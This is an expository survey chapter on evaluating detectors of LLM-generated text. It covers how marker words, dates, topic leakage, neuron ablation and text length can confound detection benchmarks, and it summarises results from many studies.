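The first four are style words and the rest are content words. Students could have written more about generative AI because it was in the news. But if some of them had an LLM write their essays, the LLM's choice of issues and terms would also have changed the content words. Leppänen and colleagues could not tell how much each cause contributed. The last two rows are the hardest to explain by the news, because both terms mean the same thing. The researchers suggest that an LLM may prefer one of them.

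A content word can therefore be evidence of authorship, so a researcher who discards all content words to control for topic may also discard some of that evidence. Researchers could check this by having LLMs answer the same questions and seeing whether they too prefer *recommendation system*.

Leppänen and colleagues also trained topic models, which group words that tend to occur together into themes, on essays from the two assignments that gave students the most freedom. They found no meaningful change in themes. But a topic model is too coarse to detect a switch from *copyright* to *intellectual property*, so a dataset that looks balanced by this method can still have differences in content words.

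The essays' average length also rose from 150 to 230 tokens, with a sharp jump around March 2023, and their type-token ratio fell from 0.617 to 0.577. The extra length alone may explain the lower ratio. The researchers take the jump in length as strong evidence that many students had started to submit essays written at least partly by LLMs. They couldn't say which essays these were, because the author type of each essay is unknown.

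### Why a word list can't judge one text

An estimate for a whole collection can be accurate even though each word is weak evidence about a single text. Suppose, following Holzwarth and colleagues, that authors used an LLM for 68% of the abstracts in December 2025, and that 33% of the other abstracts contain the word *these*. For *these* to appear in 50% of all abstracts, it must appear in about 58% of the assisted ones. Finding it in an abstract then raises the probability that the author used an LLM only from 68% to 79%. The excess is clear across tens of thousands of abstracts, but a third of the unassisted ones contain the word too.

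Rare markers have the opposite problem. After its tenfold increase in the ethics course, *delve* made up about 29 of every million tokens, or roughly one use in every 150 essays at an average of 230 tokens per essay. A teacher who looked for it would miss nearly all the essays students wrote with an LLM.

Combining many words helps, but only if the list fits the texts. In October 2024, the commercial detector GPTZero began publishing its AI Vocabulary, a list of words and phrases with an estimate, based on 3.3 million documents, of how many times more often each appears in AI text than in human text. *Can GPTZero's AI Vocabulary Distinguish Between LLM-Generated and Student-Written Essays?* (Schmalz and Tack, 2025) combined the versions published up to March 2025 into a list of 245 entries and tested it on 1,000 essays by university students, 1,000 by ChatGPT and 1,000 by Claude. The two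 models wrote on the students' assignments and were asked for a similar length.

Only 98 of the 245 entries occurred in the 3,000 essays. The list ranked phrases that people almost never write highly, much as Kobak and colleagues' ratio does. *Provides valuable insights*, supposedly 464 times as common in AI text, appeared 24 times, while *fostering*, supposedly only 9 times as common, appeared 249 times. Some entries, such as *study aims to explore*, belong in a research article and rarely fit an essay.

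Schmalz and Tack trained simple bag-of-words classifiers that could use only the listed entries, and others that could use every word in the essays. The table shows results for the classifiers that count how often each word occurs. The false positive rates are calculated from the scores they report.

| Essays to tell from students' | Words available | Accuracy | Machine essays caught | Student essays wrongly flagged |
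|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPTZero's list | 72.9% | 52.7% | 6.9% |
| ChatGPT | all words | 91.2% | 87.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude | GPTZero's list | 51.8% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude | all words | 96.4% | 95.1% | 2.3% |

Checking only whether an entry occurs, not how often, raised the list's accuracy on ChatGPT to 75.5%. The list was barely better than chance on Claude's essays, and Schmalz and Tack suspect that GPTZero's documents contained little of Claude's writing.

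The classifiers that used all the words trained on essays from the same collection as the test essays, so they could learn patterns specific to that collection. Their lead over the list therefore overstates how well they would do on other text. The list's poor score is more realistic because the list came from other documents. However, the essays were collected before GPTZero published the list, so the score reflects how the list performs on older models.

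### How marker words age

LLMs' preferences for certain words, which may come from instruction tuning, became widely known in 2024. Writers can delete these words to hide their use of an LLM or because they find them tiresome. Holzwarth and colleagues cite Geng and Trotta's *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) as evidence that authors have begun to avoid the known markers on purpose.

Student writing shows a similar pattern. Mak and Walasek (2025) examined 4,820 reports by psychology undergraduates in the United Kingdom. According to Colando and colleagues, the students' use of eight words, including *delve*, *crucial*, *intricate* and *pivotal*, rose sharply between 2023 and 2024 and then declined in 2025, possibly because students were trying to hide AI use. Students submitted the 2025 reports before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so GPT-5 can't explain the decline, but other models newer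 than those of 2024 were available and may have used the words less.

In CHI conference papers, 11 of the 17 marker words more than doubled in frequency between 2021–2022 and 2024, while five control words stayed level or declined. *Intricate*, *realm*, *unveil* and *showcase* had returned to their old levels within two years, but other markers stayed common. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* concludes that a list validated on 2024 data has a "short shelf life". A detector built in 2024 that relied on *intricate* would have missed many later papers written with the same amount of LLM help.

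Marker words can become rarer because fewer people use LLMs or because users edit more carefully, which makes LLM use hard to measure. Saad (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, tried to separate the two causes in 207,111 astronomy papers from 2015 to mid-2026. Saad estimated the rate of marker words in unassisted writing from papers published before 2020, and the rate in assisted writing from 392 papers whose authors disclosed using an LLM. The statistical model allows the markers to fade over time. The excess of marker words more than halved between 2023 and 2026, but Saad still estimates that more than half of recent papers carry traces of an LLM. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed LLM use.

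Authors who disclose using LLMs may use them differently from those who don't, so the 392 papers may not be representative of the rest. Saad also reports results under three assumptions about how often the words would appear today without LLMs, because nobody can observe that any more.

Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for biomedicine, by contrast, kept rising to the end of 2025. Their larger groups of words include many common ones that readers don't associate with AI, such as *these*, so authors who delete *delves* are unlikely to delete them.

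People can also pick up these words from LLMs. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, screened to keep unscripted speech. After ChatGPT's release, words typical of its output, such as *delve*, *boast* and *meticulous*, abruptly became more common. The researchers used comparison data to estimate how speech would have developed without ChatGPT, and attribute the difference to its release. In their experiment with 496 people, participants began using a chatbot's words after a short conversation with it and continued after a distraction task.

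Kobak and colleagues expect people's borrowing of words from LLMs to affect papers much less and more slowly than direct use of LLMs. If the effect is larger than they expect, extrapolating from the years before 2023 underestimates how often people use these words themselves and so overestimates LLM use, while deliberate avoidance of the words lowers the estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger. For a single text, borrowing is the more serious problem, because a word list can't distinguish a person who learned *delve* from a chatbot and now writes it unaided from someone who pasted in the chatbot's answer.

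## Dates and current events as evidence of authorship

Kobak and colleagues could estimate the effect of LLMs on biomedical writing because they knew when each abstract appeared. In a detection dataset, the human and machine texts often come from different years. This can be a confound, because a detector may be able to guess the label from dates, events and product names.

### Why a recent event can point either way

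An LLM's training data contain little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, so without web access it can't bring up a later event unless the user mentions it. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an LLM, asked "How is today special?", replied that it had no access to current dates or events. The human answer described *Today's Special*, a Canadian children's television show. If a dataset pairs this year's human-written news with stories by a model whose training data end earlier, a mention of a recent event suggests a human author.

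When the human texts in a dataset are old, a mention of a recent event points to an LLM instead of a human. Researchers often use human texts from before 2022 because ChatGPT did not exist then. For example, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* uses 803 human texts from before 1 January 2022, with dates confirmed by two independent methods, and 1,079 machine texts from recent LLMs. Only the machine texts in that dataset can mention an event from 2024.

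Suppose a dataset has 1,000 human texts from before 2022 and 1,000 machine texts from 2026, and 300 of the machine texts but none of the human texts mention a year after 2021. A rule that labels a text machine-written only if it mentions such a year has no false positives, and its accuracy is (300 + 1,000) / 2,000, or 65%. But if 30% of the texts people write in 2026 also mention such a year, the rule would wrongly flag all of those. Testing on this dataset would miss the problem because it has no human texts from after 2021.

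Desai and colleagues point out that a model's published training cutoff generally covers only pretraining, and later stages of training may use newer texts. They therefore treat only texts published after a model's release as certainly new to it. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has a cutoff of June 2026 and was released on 9 November.

An LLM can also write about an event supplied in its prompt. According to *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), GPT-4 wrote a news report about a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts from a one-line request. The researchers also had GPT-4o and another LLM, GLM, write 92 stories from similar prompts, and every story contained some incorrect claims. Some described real events with the wrong time, place or participants. Naming an event is therefore weaker evidence of a human author than getting its details right, and a detector given only the text can't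 check those details.

### Choosing the age of the human texts

Old human texts have reliable labels, but LLMs may have trained on them. That can affect detectors that measure how predictable a text is to an LLM, because a model's training texts are more predictable to it. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) tested human texts newer than GPT-2. Detection still worked with GPT-2 Large as the scoring model, with a slightly higher AUROC. With Qwen-2-0.5B-Instruct, a newer model that could have trained on the human texts, their scores were slightly closer to those of machine writing. In this setting, such exposure would lower a detector's measured performance.

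Exposure to test texts can instead raise a trained detector's score. The competition *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) took its human test documents from public datasets, and its organisers warn that entrants' detectors may have seen some of them. They think a large effect is unlikely, because the test used only a tiny share of those datasets and nobody had published the machine texts. But a detector that had memorised human test texts could use a lower threshold without raising its false positive rate, and so detect more machine texts.

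New human texts avoid this problem. In *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables*, Tian, Pan and Peng (2024) collected the latest film synopses from Wikipedia, news articles and introductions of arXiv papers to avoid using well-known datasets. But some of those texts may not be fully human, since scientists were already writing with LLMs by 2024.

By late 2026, new texts with a known human author were often machine-written at least in part. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 peer reviews by named reviewers, published after 22 September 2026. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, labelled 770 of them AI. Of 120 new papers on language processing, it labelled 34 human, 56 mixed and 30 AI. Even an old date does not fully guarantee human authorship. The researchers had to exclude some web pages from before 2022 because AI-written summaries had been added to them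 later.

Another disadvantage of old texts is that human writing changes. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) shows that detectors trained on older human texts increasingly mistake newer human writing for AI. On abstracts written entirely by humans, one method estimated that AI had written 2.3% of the sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The researchers propose adapting the detector to each year by training it on LLM versions of that year's abstracts and an unlabelled mixture of human and AI texts from the same year. This requires no verified human texts from that year, and the error in the detector's estimates stayed stable from 2010 to 2020.

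Researchers can also test a detector on the last years of reliably human text. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) keeps the texts from 2021 and most of 2022 out of training and uses them to measure false positives before applying the detector to later texts of unknown authorship. This test can show whether a new subject or phrase causes false positives, but only up to 2022. The held-out years are also unusual, since words about Covid were far more common then.

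### What web search changes

A chatbot that can search the web can find information about events after its training cutoff. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests this ability with questions drawn from fresh news articles. Its question-writing instructions exclude questions answerable with knowledge from before April 2025 and call for questions that take several rounds of searching. A model that can answer them has enough information to write about the same events. A recent event in a text therefore suggests a human author only if the model could not search the web and the prompt did not mention the event.

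Search does not give a model everything a reporter knows. In the fact-checking study, search results greatly reduced the number of claims that an LLM could not assess, but it still could not assess a significant share. The first report on a local council meeting may contain facts that exist nowhere online. Such facts are better evidence of a human author than a mention of a famous event, though a model can invent details that look the same.

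### Judging ideas and prose separately

Desai and colleagues examined how much dates influence LLMs that act as detectors. They gave each model a single text and a prompt, with no web access, tools or labelled examples. In this setup, an LLM can't learn from the dataset that its human texts are older than its machine texts, as a trained classifier can, but it may still apply the general knowledge that machine text was rare before 2022.

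The researchers asked for two judgments about each text, one about its ideas and one about its prose. The ideas are what the author decided to say, including the claims, events and organisation, and the prose is the wording. If an LLM rewrites a news story from 2015, the ideas are human and the prose is AI. The rewrite usually keeps the date, so the date can be good evidence about the ideas but misleading about the prose.

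The corpus combines 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web text and academic writing. It has 36,427 documents:

- 11,689 with human ideas and human prose
- 16,149 with AI ideas and AI prose
- 8,539 with human ideas and AI prose, where a model wrote, rewrote or polished the text
- 50 with AI ideas and human prose, which are stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas

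The models estimated the AI share of the ideas and of the prose, and a share of 0.5 or more counted as AI. The averages in the table give the four groups equal weight. The last column covers only 50 stories, so one story changes a detector's average for ideas by half a percentage point. The ProseLens detector was trained to judge prose, and the IdeaLens detector was trained to judge ideas.

| Detector | Prose, average (%) | Prose, when ideas are human and prose is AI (%) | Ideas, average (%) | Ideas, when ideas are AI and prose is human (%) |
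|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.3 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.0 | 82.4 | 88.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.6 | 81.3 | 88.6 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.7 | 62.5 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Pangram 4.1 | 97.6 (three groups) | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| ProseLens | 84.9 | 45.7 | not scored | not scored |
| IdeaLens | not scored | not scored | 87.1 | 68.0 |

The researchers did not score Pangram on AI prose with human ideas because it defines AI prose differently. They count any text that has passed through an LLM, while Pangram requires more editing. In one of their datasets, the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. On the three groups that allow a comparison, the top three LLMs in the table reached 98% to 99% and Pangram reached 98%. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 fully human English texts as AI, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one.

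This ability is recent. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) got both judgments right for 27% of the texts, averaged over the four groups, compared with 91% for Claude Fable 5.2.

To judge who had the ideas in a text, models need to be told what counts as an idea. In a test on about 5,500 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly classified 64.2% of those with AI prose and human ideas when the prompt asked only who had the ideas. Its accuracy on these documents rose to 84.2% when the prompt included definitions, and to 96.7% with the final prompt, which also asks for evidence and reasoning. Without definitions, the model probably often took AI wording as a sign of AI ideas.

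### When a model argues from a date

The models also explained their judgments. In 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text predated LLMs. This conclusion was correct for those texts, but when Opus 5.5 used the same argument on texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

The argument is flawed because a text can be written long after the dates it mentions. An LLM can rewrite a 2015 article in 2026 and keep every year in it. But the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the dates caused the errors. Opus 5.5 may have used dates mainly when the prose offered little other evidence, for example after a very light edit, and it might have made the same mistakes without them.

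To test the effect directly, Desai and colleagues took the 190 documents in the sample that mention a year, changed every year to 2026, and ran each model on both versions. Because models can give different answers to the same prompt, they also ran the unchanged texts a second time. The table shows how many of the 190 verdicts changed.

| Detector | Ideas, years changed | Ideas, plain rerun | Prose, years changed | Prose, plain rerun |
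|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

For the three strong models, changing the years had no more effect than running the same prompt again, so the dates in their explanations seem to be supporting arguments rather than the basis for their verdicts. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 verdicts on ideas, 29 of them to AI, and its accuracy on ideas dropped from 84.7% to 69.5%. The old dates had apparently helped it recognize the human texts.

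Its accuracy on prose rose from 68.9% to 71.6%, as 18 verdicts switched to AI and 4 to human. More than half of the 190 documents had AI prose, so a general shift towards AI verdicts could correct some errors while creating others.

The test changes every year in the text to 2026 but leaves other evidence of time. An article about the 2016 Olympics still names the athletes, and a technical paper still names outdated software. Web addresses also keep their years, and arXiv identifiers still show the year and month of submission. A strong model could still tell that a text is old, so the result shows only that it doesn't depend on explicit years.

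### Testing on texts newer than the models

All 24 datasets are public, so some of the texts could have been in the models' training data. Desai and colleagues therefore tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories that were new to both. Fifty were human stories that 20 magazines and other venues published between 1 and 16 October 2026. The two models wrote another 100 from human stories, half with AI ideas and half with human ones. The remaining 50 were people's retellings of AI ideas.

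Opus 5.5 was right about the prose of 98.7% of these stories and GPT-6.1 Sol about 96.5%, compared with 99.2% and 98.1% on the fiction in the full corpus. On ideas, Opus 5.5 did slightly better on the new stories (89.7% against 89.2%), while GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 90.5% to 87.1%. These gaps are small, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the high scores. However, the 50 retellings seem to come from the same dataset as those in the main corpus, so that quarter of the test may be of little use for measuring the effect of newness.

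A larger test used 1,000 US news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026. Nobody could verify who wrote them, so the researchers compared the models with Pangram, which labelled 188 articles AI and 812 human.

| Detector | Pangram's AI articles also called AI (%) | Pangram's human articles called AI (%) | Overall agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.2 | 1.8 | 97.6 |
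| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100.0 | 5.0 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 78.2 | 0.5 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.1 | 3.4 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.0 | 20.6 | 78.6 |

The table measures Fable 5.2's agreement with Pangram, not its accuracy. If Pangram missed an article by a new model and Fable 5.2 recognised it, the table would count that as Fable 5.2's false alarm. If both missed it, the table would count it as agreement.

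DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misclassified 20.6% of Pangram's human articles as AI, compared with 2.15% of the human texts in the main corpus. A detector that relies on old dates to recognize human text would be expected to show this gap, since Pangram's articles are new and none could appear to predate LLMs. The comparison can't establish the cause, because the genre and the model's reasoning setting also changed. But a benchmark of mostly old human texts could make such a detector's false positive rate look far lower than it would be on current news.

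### Baselines that see only the date or the topic

Changing the years in texts shows whether a particular detector uses them, while a date-only baseline shows how accurately a dataset's texts can be classified by dates alone. The baseline learns a cut-off year from the training texts, then classifies each test text by the latest year it mentions. If the baseline scores well above chance, a detector's score on that dataset is not clean evidence that the detector recognises authorship.

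The best demonstration comes from membership inference, the related problem of telling whether a given text was in a model's training data. Researchers test methods for this on texts that the model trained on and texts that it didn't, often taking the first from before a cutoff date and the second from after it. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets with "blind" methods, which never consult the model. These methods have no information about what the model trained on, so they should do no better than guessing, but they beat the best published results on all eight datasets.

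The WikiMIA dataset takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-training texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. Without using the model, a rule that labeled a text as training data whenever all its dates fell before 2023 caught 52.3% of the training texts at a 5% false positive rate. The best published method, which used the model, caught 43.2%, and a bag-of-words classifier caught 94.7%.

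A narrower gap in time weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues also compared arXiv papers from February 2023, which were in the training data, with papers from March 2023, which were not. The term "GPT-4" was about 25 times as likely to appear in the March papers, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Even so, single words identified only 2.7% of the training papers at a 1% false positive rate, barely more than the 2.5% that the best published method identified.

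Matching publication dates is not always enough either. Another dataset compares books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, all first published between 1850 and 1910. The library added some before February 2019 and others later, and changed the format of the opening notes in between. For instance, links to the web version of a book once ended in ".htm" and later in ".html". With such details, a blind method caught 55.1% of the training books at a 1% false positive rate. It still caught 16.6% using only the text of the books.

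Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers split one collection at random into training and test texts. Researchers can't split texts by authorship this way, because a person and an LLM can't have written the same text, but they can have people and models write on the same subjects during the same weeks. A bag-of-words classifier also doesn't work as a blind baseline here, because word choice can be real evidence of who wrote a text. The baseline must use only the dates, or only a title or a few keywords.

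Desai and colleagues ran a topic-only baseline for the harder task of naming a text's human author, because a model might name the right person only because it knows who works on the subject. They used 34 papers on language processing that appeared after Opus 5.5's training cutoff and that Pangram labelled human. Opus 5.5 had to name one early-career and one senior researcher working on the problem, from either five keywords or the title and abstract. It also had to name the likely junior and senior authors from the full text.

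| What Opus 5.5 received | Papers for which it named at least one author (%) |
|---|---|
| Five topic keywords | 12 |
| Title and abstract | 53 |
| Full main text | 76 |

Topic clearly helps a lot, since the title and abstract alone were enough for about half of the papers. The remaining gain may not come from style, because a full paper also contains its methods, examples and citations of the authors' earlier work, and the questions differed slightly. With only 34 papers, each one accounts for about three percentage points.

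Topic was much less useful for identifying the authors of peer reviews. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer in 2.0% of 789 cases when given the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and in 28.4% when given the full review. Many researchers could review a given paper, so its topic is weak evidence of which of them did. Self-citations can still reveal the reviewer. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and in 17% of the others.

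The researchers also tried the reverse, having Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of each text while preserving its content. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41.2% to about 16% on private peer reviews, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on papers. A paper's topic and details seem to identify its authors more than its wording does, whereas wording mattered much more for the private reviews.

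## Student essays: training on some topics and testing on others

Topic was a problem in research on human authorship long before LLMs existed. In authorship verification, a program predicts whether the same person wrote two texts. Two football reports share many words no matter who wrote them, so a program can appear to recognise authors when it is only detecting a shared topic. Researchers usually guard against this with a cross-topic test, an out-of-domain test on topics that were not in the training data. The same test works for detectors of machine text.

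### New topics that aren't new

A cross-topic test assumes that topics with different labels have different content. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) use the term topic leakage for cases where this assumption fails, such as when the training texts are about restaurants and the test texts are about cooking. They studied a large set of fan fiction in which the topic is the original story. When they picked 70 topics at random, the training and test halves contained closely related topics such as *X-Men: Evolution* and *X-Men: The Movie*.

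To reduce leakage, they chose topics one at a time, comparing each candidate with the topics already chosen. They measured similarity with SentenceBERT, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are close. At each step they added the topic with the lowest score:

leakage score = mean similarity × highest similarity

A topic with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to two chosen topics scores 0.63, while one with similarities of 0.7 and 0.7 scores 0.49. Both have a mean similarity of 0.7, but the first scores higher because it is nearly a duplicate of one of the chosen topics.

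Sawatphol and colleagues also built a model that could use little except topic words. They masked the most frequent words, so that "The dogs and cats are running in the garden" kept only *dogs*, *cats*, *running* and *garden*. On a combined score with a maximum of 1.0, this model reached 0.874 with random topics and 0.852 with dissimilar ones. The best model, which compares short strings of characters, scored about 0.93 on both. Choosing dissimilar topics hurt the topic model most, but lowered its score by only 0.022. Either a lot of leakage remained, or people's content words also help identify them, as they may have done in the ethics course.

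### An essay collection made for a competition

Topic splits for LLM detection often use DAIGT, a collection that began with a 2023 machine-learning competition on Kaggle to separate student essays from machine-written ones. The official training essays answered only two prompts, and according to the Kaggle user alejopaullier in *daigt external dataset*, students wrote all of them. Another user, thedrcat (2023), therefore combined them in *daigt proper train dataset* with student essays from the PERSUADE corpus and machine essays that several entrants had generated.

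Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, count 27,371 student essays and 17,497 machine essays in DAIGT, from 11 models and on 23 topics. However, their table lists only 15 topics, from distance learning (5,554 essays) to phones and driving (1,583), and the essays on these topics add up to the whole collection. Their sources include 1,378 official essays, and the totals add up only if LLMs wrote three of them. A competition entrant who trained on the official data alone would then have had only three machine-written essays to learn from.

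A detector trained on some topics and tested on others can still use differences between the sources of the student and machine essays if both halves of the split draw on the same sources. The student essays come mostly from one corpus, which The Learning Agency describes as annotated for argument structure and quality. The machine essays come from many separate efforts, each with its own prompts and formatting. For example, alejopaullier's 2,421 ChatGPT texts were left over from a different competition.

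### Finding the neurons that respond to topic words

Borile and Abrate wanted to know whether they could remove a detector's reliance on topic after training. They divided their texts in three ways:

- Training texts: DAIGT essays on two topics, car-free cities and distance learning.
- New topics: DAIGT essays on the remaining topics.
- New domains: texts from other collections, including HC3.

They then trained BERT, a pretrained language model similar to RoBERTa, to separate student essays from machine essays. On unseen essays about the two training topics, it was over 97% accurate.

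The next step was to find words typical of each topic. Where the topics were known, they used TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. The standard form is

weight = uses of the word in the text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

If 500 of 1,000 essays contain *car* and 900 contain *people*, an essay that uses each word ten times gives *car* a weight of 6.9 and *people* a weight of 1.1. A word that occurs in every essay gets a weight of zero. The researchers' keywords for car-free cities include *car*, *usage*, *limiting* and *air*, but also *people*, which is a keyword for essays on the electoral college too.

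For texts without topic labels, they used a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each text as a mixture of themes and each theme as a list of words with probabilities. The most probable words in each theme become the keywords.

BERT has 12 layers, and each contains 3,072 intermediate neurons, or 36,864 in total. For each token, a neuron produces a number called its activation. Borile and Abrate scored every neuron at the keywords, mainly with a method called integrated gradients. It raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value, *a*, and adds up the effect on the detector's output, *F*:

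score = a × average slope of F between activation 0 and activation a

If the activation is 2 and the output rises by 0.1 on average for each unit, the score is 0.2. The researchers estimated the average from five steps.

Machine essays might use *car* differently from student essays, so a neuron that scores high at *car* isn't necessarily a confound. The researchers therefore ranked the neurons separately for student and machine essays and selected only those near the top of both lists. They called these confounding neurons, reasoning that a neuron that responds strongly to topic words whoever wrote them is tracking the topic. They then set the activations of these neurons to zero for every text, one neuron after another up to 50, and left the rest of the detector unchanged.

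### Accuracy before and after

The table shows accuracy on each set of test texts. The "before" figures are the final accuracy minus the reported gain.

| Test texts | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIGT, new topics | 93 | 95 | 1.7 |
| HC3, questions and answers | 76 | 83 | 6.9 |
| XSum, news | 86 | 89 | 3.0 |
| M4, mainly Wikipedia and arXiv | 63 | 66 | 3.4 |
| Ghostbuster, essays, news and fiction | 74 | 76 | 2.1 |

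According to Borile and Abrate, switching off as few as 20 neurons, about 0.05% of the total, is enough for gains of up to 6.9 points. Switching off random neurons changed little. Over five random seeds, the average gain was 5.2 points on HC3, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and 2.0 points on the new essay topics. The neurons' positions also fit the explanation, since most confounding neurons were in the early layers, while the neurons that mattered most for the final verdict were almost all in the last ones. Switching off those late neurons lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.7 points.

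The method works only if the keywords are about topic alone. On DAIGT, the researchers had LDA find 30 themes, twice the number of topics. Some themes mixed student and machine essays, but two separated the labels perfectly within a single essay topic, so students and LLMs used recognisably different vocabulary on the same prompt. When the researchers trained on the mixed themes and switched off the neurons they found, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.4 points. With the themes that separated the labels, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on new essay topics and by 4.1 and 5.2 points on the other collections, apparently because the neurons that responded to those keywords were useful for detecting authorship.

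### How much of this is topic?

The experiment shows that a detector can depend on neurons that respond to topic words, and that its accuracy can rise without them. Since nothing else changed, their removal must have caused the rise. It is less clear whether topic was the detector's main problem.

Before any neurons were switched off, the detector was 93% accurate on new essay topics, a few points below its accuracy on familiar ones. Some of the new topics were related to the training topics. For example, a detector trained on essays about car-free cities was tested on essays about driverless cars and about phones and driving. Accuracy fell much more on other collections, where register, source and LLM change along with subject. On HC3 it fell by more than 20 points, and switching off neurons recovered about a third of that loss.

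Borile and Abrate acknowledge that they can't control precisely which confounds the neurons capture. A neuron that responds to *students* and *school* might also respond to the general style of a school essay. Results from their second scoring method, which ranked neurons by how well their activations predict a text's topic, add to this doubt. With this ranking, the researchers could switch off about 10,000 neurons, over a quarter of the total, and still gain 6.1 points on HC3. With so many neurons removed, the gain is hardly specific to topic. It might come simply from the detector fitting its training essays less closely.

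The study also reports only accuracy. Switching off neurons could change accuracy by shifting every score up or down, without improving the ranking of human and machine texts. *MAGE*'s out-of-domain test showed how much such a shift can matter. M4 and Ghostbuster contain five to six times as many machine texts as human ones. If the test sets had the same proportions, labelling every text as machine-written would score 85% on M4 and 83% on Ghostbuster, more than the detector did with or without the neurons.

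The results also depend on the model and the training data. With RoBERTa instead of BERT, the gain on HC3 shrank to 0.4 points and the gain on M4 grew to about 6. A BERT detector trained on two of HC3's sources was 88% accurate on student essays but only 74% accurate on HC3's other sources. HC3's labelled topics are really sources with different registers, and a change from Reddit to Wikipedia seems to have been harder for this detector than a change to a different collection.

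### Splitting HC3 and DAIGT by topic

Amangeldi, Alikhanov and colleagues (2026), in *AI Generated Text Detection*, took a simpler approach and changed only how they divided the data. They combined HC3 and DAIGT into 124,195 texts in 20 categories, which are HC3's five sources and DAIGT's essay topics. They first split the texts at random, but even logistic regression did suspiciously well, and they concluded that it was learning the vocabulary of particular topics. They give no figure for the random split. They then assigned whole categories to training (five), validation (eight) or testing (seven).

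The table shows results on the seven test categories, which contain 9,717 human and 3,594 machine texts. The last two columns are calculated from the reported errors. The BiLSTM is a neural network that processes the words in order, both forwards and backwards, and DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Detector | Accuracy (%) | Machine texts caught (%) | Human texts wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
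| Label everything human | 73.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 82.9 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| BiLSTM | 88.9 | 82.1 | 8.6 |
| DistilBERT | 88.1 | 92.4 | 13.5 |

The logistic regression was 99.2% accurate on its training texts, 16 points higher than on the test texts. Topic probably accounts for part of that gap, but any classifier does better on the texts it trained on, and we can't tell how much is due to topic without the random-split result. Before training, the researchers removed common English words such as *the* and *of*, which are the least tied to any subject, so the classifier had to rely more on content words. Its weak test result is therefore poor evidence for their conclusion that detectors need to model meaning in context.

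Accuracy also varied with the categories that were held out. DistilBERT reached about 95% on the validation categories and 88% on the test categories, and it had trained on neither. Choosing the model's settings on the validation texts may explain some of the difference, but probably wouldn't explain all seven points. Accuracy measured on a single topic split can therefore depend on which topics are in the test set.

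### Length in place of topic

Even when topic is controlled, detectors can also use text length as a shortcut. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, studied detectors that need only a handful of texts from the LLM in question. For training, they collected human posts from two Reddit politics forums and had the older LLMs GPT-2 and OPT continue such posts. They cut every text at the last sentence boundary before the 64th token. Otherwise, a detector could have used length to tell the human and LLM texts apart, because the LLMs generated 512 tokens at a time.

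They trained one of their comparison detectors, ProtoNet, in three ways and tested it on Amazon reviews. The score is an AUROC restricted to false positive rates of up to 1%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5.

| Controls on the training texts | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.765 |
| Topic only | 0.769 |
| Topic and length | 0.844 |

Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that the detector learned length as a shortcut when only topic was controlled. That would fit the election example. But the detector with no controls did equally badly, so length may have been its main cue too. The researchers didn't test a version with only length controlled, which would have shown whether matching the topic matters once the lengths are equal.

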